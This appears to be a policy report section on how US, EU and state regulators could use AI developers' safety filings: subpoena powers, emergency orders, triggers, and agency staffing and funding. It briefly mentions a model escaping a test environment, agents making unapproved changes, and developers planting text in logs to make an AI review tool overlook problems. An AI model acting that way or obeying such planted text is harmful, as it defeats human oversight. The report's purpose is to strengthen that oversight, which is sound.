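An administrative subpoena is an order from an agency, not a judge, to produce documents or testify. An agency can issue one only if Congress has given it that power. The lenient *Morton Salt* test for compulsory reports also applies to subpoenas. In that case the Supreme Court compared agencies to grand juries, which may investigate on suspicion alone or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

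A US regulator doesn't need a trigger to send a subpoena, but a trigger helps if the company resists. Agencies generally have to ask a court to enforce their subpoenas, and courts can refuse if the real purpose is harassment. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors news media, because it looked like retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI regulator could answer an accusation of retaliation by showing that a rule it had set earlier called for the inquiry.

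The FTC is already investigating AI developers, as Walker (2026) reported on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency is seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

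Demands are that long partly because the agency starts without regular reports. An agency that already had two years of figures on testing and human review could have asked about the quarters in which those figures changed.

The FTC's authority also fits the problem imperfectly, because its inquiry concerns consumer protection, which covers unfair or deceptive conduct. If Northmoor falsely told customers that people approve every change to its monitoring software, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. But if Northmoor had promised nothing, the FTC would find it much harder to describe a fall in internal review as a harm to consumers.

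Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is better suited to an industry-wide inquiry. It lets the FTC order companies to file annual or special reports, or answer written questions, about their business and practices, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used it to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later.

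Section 6(b) might let the FTC require AI developers to report metrics every year. In the 1970s the FTC used it to collect annual figures from several hundred large manufacturers on each of their lines of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. The agency would probably need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and later commissioners could end the collection, as they did with the manufacturers' reports. But the FTC could start collecting the metrics before Congress passes an AI law.

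### The European sequence

Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission, acting through the office, can then request information, evaluate the model and require changes. It can also request information without an alert.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, appointing independent experts and asking for access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict,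 withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also order measures to reduce it.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, though Mondaq gives 29 August. The safety requests covered outside testing and how companies monitor models already on the market. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that requests to Anthropic and OpenAI followed the panel's advice. The office sent the specific questions about incidents on 6 November, almost four months after the Hugging Face breach. Regular incident counts would have given it some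 aggregate information much sooner.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether it applies. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Even under this broad reading, the Act doesn't cover internal deployment until a model has escaped or gone on sale, and by then a warning from internal metrics would have lost much of its value.

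### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act offers a faster route to investigation, but mainly for the largest developers. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an ad hoc assessment of a very large developer at any time. One permitted purpose is monitoring significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to the company's operations. A sharp fall in human review could qualify as such a change. An assessment could also check an earlier finding or whether the company had carried out corrective action.

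Between regular reports, the licensed private assessors, or IVOs, would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The developer would have 21 days from receiving it to tell the Under Secretary how it was responding. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

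Smaller companies that still count as large developers would have to file quarterly summaries, but the Under Secretary could not order an ad hoc assessment of them. The bill also doesn't give the Under Secretary a general subpoena power. An official who read a worrying summary from such a company could write to its named contact, but the bill doesn't require the contact to answer. Two short additions to the bill would fix this by extending ad hoc assessments to every large developer and granting a subpoena power.

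Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism is fair, because the most useful order for many problems would be modest, such as requiring a developer to restore human review in one team within 30 days.

### Emergency orders

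The FRONTIER Act and the blueprint by the advocacy group ARI would both let officials stop dangerous work, but they would involve the courts at very different points.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials whose offices the statute names |
| Ground for the order | An imminent catastrophic risk from developing, releasing or internally using a model | Present or imminent severe harm |
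| First period | Up to 45 days | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for an extension |
| Next period | A final order of 90 days, which the Secretary can renew | The order stays in force while the court decides, but lapses after a fixed time without a ruling |
| Court review | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | As soon as the government wants more than 72 hours |
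| What the court asks | Whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful | Whether substantial evidence supports it |

Under the bill, the Secretary must give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within another 30 days. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary, who issued it, also decides whether the government has done so.

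A mistaken order that stopped all of Northmoor's computing for 45 days would waste about $740 million at the company's usual spending rate. The bill lets the Secretary write a narrower order, such as one that bars agents from changing the training code but lets other research continue. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and people who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

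ARI's early court review is the better safeguard, because 45 days is a long time for a company to wait for an independent decision. But 72 hours leaves officials little time to prepare technical evidence about a model they may never have seen. Congress could let the first order last ten days and require the government to go to court within that time. Regular reports would help officials prepare, since they would already know which models the company was running and what its agents could do without approval.

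No metric in a quarterly report could justify an emergency order by itself. A 4% review share might explain why nobody noticed a dangerous model, but the government would still need evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Mandatory or discretionary triggers

Officials who can choose whether to act may give in to pressure from a company, or from a president who wants its next model released quickly. They may also be busy, or doubt the data, as car safety regulators did with GM's faulty ignition switches. US courts offer little protection against inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, unless the statute limits the agency's discretion. Changing "may" to "shall" in the statute can therefore matter a great deal, because it can limit that discretion.

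However, if officials had to act on unproven metrics, they would respond to many false alarms, and developers would know exactly which figure to stay below. The best compromise is to require the steps that take little work and leave the more demanding ones to the regulator's judgement. The regulator would have to send a query after every trigger and, once it had the answer, either take a further step or record why it had not.

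A few triggers should make an examination mandatory, such as a required figure that is still missing 30 days after a warning, or good evidence that a filed figure is false. These triggers concern the honesty of the reporting system, so the regulator can apply them without knowing what value of a metric is dangerous. Penalties and emergency orders should remain discretionary because they depend on the facts of each case.

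The regulator could keep some of its statistical cut-offs secret so that developers can't aim to land just inside them. The US tax authority does this with the formula it uses to score returns for possible audit. Secrecy is acceptable for deciding whom to question, but any limit that developers are required to meet must be public.

Because the filings would be confidential, outsiders could not tell whether officials had ignored a trigger. Each year, an inspector general, who audits an agency from within but also reports to Congress, should therefore review any triggers that officials did not act on. Even a simple count of triggers and the responses to them would help. If 30 triggers had led to 30 queries but no examinations in three years, Congress could ask whether the triggers were too sensitive or the officials too cautious.

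### Punishing a truthful report

A bad figure alone shouldn't lead to a penalty, but the regulator also needs a policy for truthful reports that reveal a breach, such as Northmoor's 60 unapproved changes. US courts don't extend the privilege against self-incrimination to corporations, so companies can't refuse to file on that ground. They can still decide not to look for problems, or describe them vaguely.

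California's maximum fines can give a developer a financial reason to hide a breach. Suppose Northmoor breaks a safety commitment and would be fined $1 million if it admitted this. If it hides the breach, its misleading statement is a second violation, so it pays $2 million if the state finds out. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, hiding the breach costs an average of $500,000, half as much as admitting it. Admitting the breach is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 50%, the fine for concealment is higher, or the fine for an admitted breach is lower.

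US aviation provides a useful model. Pilots who break a rule can report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator may still find that they broke the rule, but it generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another recent violation.

An AI regulator could do the same for a developer that reported an accidental breach before being asked. The finding would stand, the company would have to fix the problem, and examiners would check the fix. The regulator would waive or sharply reduce the fine for a first breach. It should give no discount to a company that knowingly kept breaking a commitment. Otherwise, a developer could stop reviewing its agents' work to save money and still get the discount by reporting the breach on time each quarter.

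## Giving an agency the capacity to use the reports

If a rule requires the agency to send a query after every trigger, the agency needs staff who can write the query and understand the answer. The reports create six kinds of work, and few people could do all of them well.

| Work | What staff do | Skills | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure intake | Receive filings, record when they arrived and control who opens them | Security engineering, record-keeping | Isolated servers |
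| Data checking | Find blanks, recompute totals and compare filings with incident reports | Auditing, data engineering | Ordinary servers |
| Technical analysis | Work out what could have moved a figure | AI research, statistics | Modest, unless staff run experiments |
| Follow-up | Write questions and judge the answers | AI research, law | Little |
| Examination | Sample logs, interview employees and repeat tests | Auditing, AI engineering, cybersecurity | Enough chips to run a frontier model |
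| Litigation | Enforce subpoenas and defend penalties | Trial law, expert testimony | A searchable archive |

Examinations need by far the most computing power. The agency should leave the model's weights with the developer, so examiners would usually have to use part of the developer's cluster, where the company could watch them work. Examiners should at least bring their own test questions and decide when to run them.

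### How many people

Suppose eight developers each file quarterly reports, and an analyst needs 80 hours to check and interpret each report. Each year, the agency also receives ten material-change filings that take 40 hours each and carries out six examinations that take 1,500 hours each.

32 × 80 + 10 × 40 + 6 × 1,500 = 2,560 + 400 + 9,000 = 11,960 hours

One employee might have 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings, so the agency needs about eight people. Examinations take three-quarters of their time.

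| Change to the assumptions | Hours a year | Staff | Share spent on examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,960 | 8 | 75% |
| Every filing takes twice as long to read | 14,920 | 10 | 60% |
| Every developer makes a material-change filing each month | 15,400 | 10 | 58% |
| The agency carries out 12 examinations | 20,960 | 14 | 86% |
| The agency examines all eight developers in five areas of risk | 62,960 | 42 | 95% |
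| The agency carries out no examinations | 2,960 | 2 | 0% |

The inputs are invented, but 1,500 hours for an examination is not excessive. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 800 hours by the same measure, when the company cooperated and METR had three questions to answer. The 42-person row follows ARI's blueprint, under which examiners would cover five areas at every developer: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, hacking, automated AI R&D, manipulation, and models acting autonomously.

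An agency with two staff could read every filing but couldn't carry out investigations. If a legislature funds only a reporting portal and a few analysts, the agency will be able to do little more than read the reports.

Annual averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. If three developers had serious incidents in the same month, as could easily have happened in the summer of 2026, the agency might need to finish three examinations in ten weeks. The examinations would take 4,500 hours, and each employee has fewer than 300 hours available in that time, so the agency would need about 16 people. An agency of eight would have to borrow staff or delay two of the examinations.

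The estimate leaves out managers, rule-writing and lawsuits. One contested subpoena could occupy two lawyers for a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would also give the new Under Secretary of Commerce only 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of private assessors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would have to write these rules while it was still hiring.

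### The US centre

The natural place for this work in Washington is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its official NIST page.

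CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helps industry write voluntary standards. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers. CSIS lists five companies that have agreed to let it test models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. None of these companies has to send CAISI regular figures about its internal work.

Under its mandate, the centre is also industry's main point of contact in government and must resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. These duties could conflict with investigating developers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split the commission in 1974 and created the NRC. If Congress gives CAISI the reports, it should put the people who examine developers in a separate office from the people who help them.

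The centre's budget is small. In an April letter to Congress, ARI (2026) and other groups noted that the centre had received $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The administration requests an extra $16 million for the centre in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, for a total of $27 million. A June presentation by the agency's budget office, NIST (2026), rounds the total up to $28 million. Congress was still working on the budget at the time.

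The extra money would create 34 jobs, including AI scientists, evaluation specialists and two experts in offensive hacking. The list has no auditors, lawyers or investigators, because the plan is to test models faster. NIST would measure success by the number of evaluation reports the centre publishes, eight in 2027 instead of four. The submission lists 93 positions across all of NIST's AI work but gives no separate number for the centre.

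NIST budgets the 34 jobs as 25 full-time staff in the first year to allow for hiring delays, at $5.1 million in pay and benefits, or about $203,000 each. With equipment, contracts and other costs, the increase comes to about $642,000 per person. At that rate, the eight-person reporting team estimated above would cost roughly $5 million a year, and the 42-person team about $27 million, as much as NIST wants for the whole centre.

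The centre has also had high turnover in its leadership, which money would not fix. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that he had recently worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Curi reported in July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

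The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that the centre was no longer releasing results on Chinese models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

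Supporters of closer ties with the White House think they could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They would add few staff, since the science adviser's office has 33 full-time staff and $8 million, according to a House Science Committee briefing (2026). The larger problem is independence, because developers lobby the White House constantly, and an examiner who answers to it may hesitate to open a case against a company the president has just praised.

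### The other recipients

California already has a portal for the reports that SB 53 requires, linked from the web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The page appears under the office's cybersecurity centre, which is a more obvious place to handle reports of break-ins than to judge whether people still supervise AI research. The page gives no staff numbers or budget for the work.

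California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and developer, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department would give better advice if it could see the filings, but another agency receives them.

New York's Department of Financial Services has long paid for bank and insurance supervision by charging the companies it supervises, and its examiners know how to inspect reluctant businesses. Governor Hochul's announcement of the department's AI unit included no headcount or budget.

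The EU AI Office is much larger than CAISSI, but comparing CAISSI with the whole office would exaggerate the difference. The European Commission has put the office's staff at more than 125. That figure covers research funding and industrial policy as well as supervision, and only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety.

Britain has the strongest technical team, at the UK AI Security Institute, which cites £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. But the institute's powers are the weakest. Like CAISI, it tests models with their developers' consent and cannot order a company to file anything. If Britain passed a reporting law, it would have people who could understand the reports but would still need auditors and lawyers.

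### Reports that nobody used

Banks and other financial firms must tell the US Treasury about transactions that might involve crime. In the 2023 fiscal year they filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. The Treasury bureau that collects them has roughly 300 staff, so there are about 15,000 reports for each employee.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter reporting duties, surveyed 19 of these banks about their reports for 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator can find one in the database years later without contacting the bank. Still, most reports get little attention when they arrive.

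The economist Előd Takáts has explained why banks file so many reports. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a crime but loses little by reporting an innocent customer, so it reports on weak suspicion. The serious cases then become harder to find. In his model, raising the fines can make the reports less useful, because banks respond by filing even more.

Thirty-two quarterly reports a year would not overwhelm the agency, but material-change filings and incident reports could if developers faced large fines for failing to report and none for reporting trivia. AI agents run millions of tasks, so a vague definition of an incident could produce thousands of reports a week. The agency should have developers count minor events in the quarterly form and file separate reports only for serious ones.

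Even a moderate volume of reports can overwhelm a badly staffed office. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA, the car safety agency, had one employee doing the initial sorting of about 330 consumer complaints a day.

An agency can also understand a warning and ignore it, as happened before two bank failures where more analysts would not have helped. Senate investigators found that examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual in the five years to 2008, yet the agency took little forceful action before the bank collapsed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks.

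The Commerce Department, which would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act, faces similar allegations about smuggled AI chips. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former employee claims that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that directors did nothing. The article's sources are anonymous, but the public record shows that the department added no companies to its main export blacklist for over a year. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's big customers, for months until Nvidia's lawyers got in touch, after which the Justice Department took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, after the story became a scandal.

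### Paying for the work and hiring people to do it

Fees on developers are the most dependable source of money. Congress already makes the NRC recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. If eight developers shared a $27 million budget equally, each would pay about $3.4 million a year, roughly what Northmoor spends on computing power in five hours.

The weakness of funding an agency through fees is that it comes to depend on the companies that pay them. Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, which gave officials a reason to please it. If only five developers paid fees, each would supply 20% of the agency's revenue on average. The law should therefore set the fee formula, send the fees to the Treasury and let the agency keep a reserve large enough to cover the loss of its biggest payer. Congress could still leave the agency short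 of funds by refusing to release the money.

Hiring is harder. The senior technical jobs in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279, and frontier developers offer several times as much once shares are included. NIST also requires CAISSI staff to be US citizens and to work mostly in person, in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out many of the field's researchers. Congress has exempted bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale and could do the same for this agency. Higher pay would attract some people, but the agency couldn't match the shares developers offer, and staff who expect to join a developer later may be reluctant to upset one.

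*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre. Such centres are private organisations that work for the government under long contracts, so they can recruit from the same pool as industry. The centre could do the technical analysis and run tests, but its employees could not decide whether to penalise a company. The agency would still need officials who understood the work well enough to disagree with the centre.

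### Examiners who stay at the company

The Federal Reserve assigns standing teams to the largest banks, and ARI would do the same for AI developers. An examiner who is at a developer every week learns which logs are reliable and whom to ask, so a query that would take an outsider a month might take a day. Two examiners at each of eight developers would cost about $3.3 million in pay and benefits for all 16. That is affordable, and having examiners already in place would reduce the rush when several developers have incidents at once.

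But examiners can start to see the company's problems as the company sees them. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. He reported that staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the Fed. One interviewee had noticed the deference within weeks of arriving. An AI examiner would depend on the developer for explanations even more than a bank examiner does, because there are fewer textbooks and almost no former regulators to ask.

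Moving examiners to another company every couple of years would help keep them impartial, though the agency would lose some of what they had learned about the previous one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its inspectors stay at a plant for up to seven years, which is far too long for AI. A second team at headquarters should review the figures without talking to the company, so that someone with no ties to it can ask why a falling review share didn't lead to an examination.

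### Buying and sharing capacity

IVOs, the licensed private assessors, could supply extra examiners. ARI expects that, as the number of developers and models grows, the government will face a shortage "of volume, not competence". If IVOs did all six examinations in the estimate and officials repeated a fifth of the work, the agency would save 7,200 hours, the work of nearly five of its eight staff.

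The agency would spend some of those hours licensing IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review each applicant's methods, staff and independence from the industry. They would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had flagged the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. An agency with no examiners of its own couldn't make that judgement. ARI would therefore have the government always do some examinations in every area, and hand over work only where it had certified that there was enough accredited capacity. IVOs would also recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the agency, so in the first years licensing them might mostly move people between the agency and the IVOs.

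States and the federal government could pool their analysis. If California, New York and Illinois each spent 2,960 hours reading the same eight companies' filings, having one shared team read them instead could save 5,920 hours, about four full-time jobs. Insurance regulators already work this way. Insurers file common financial statements with an association of state commissioners, which analyses them for its members.

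Sharing a team would require states to accept common definitions and equivalent secrecy rules, and a mistake by the team would mislead everyone relying on it. If the team were inside the Commerce Department, a president could close it and leave the states with nothing. The states should host the team themselves, or at least keep their own copies of the filings and the right to reanalyse them.

### AI tools for reading filings

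AI tools would help a small staff more with examinations than with filings. In the estimate, cutting examination time by 20% would save 1,800 hours, while halving the time spent on filings would save 1,480, about one person's work. During examinations, the tools could search logs, for instance to sort thousands of jobs into training and evaluation or to find reviews that lasted only a few seconds.

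The best AI tools for reading the records come from the companies under examination. An agency that used Claude to read OpenAI's records would be exposing one developer's secrets to another's product, and if it used Claude on Anthropic's records, it would be relying on a company's own model to find that company's faults. An open-weight model running on the agency's own computers would avoid both problems, though it would probably be less capable. A developer could also plant text in its logs that makes the tool overlook something. Examiners should themselves read a random sample of the records, including some that the tool marked as harmless, and compare their results with the tool's.
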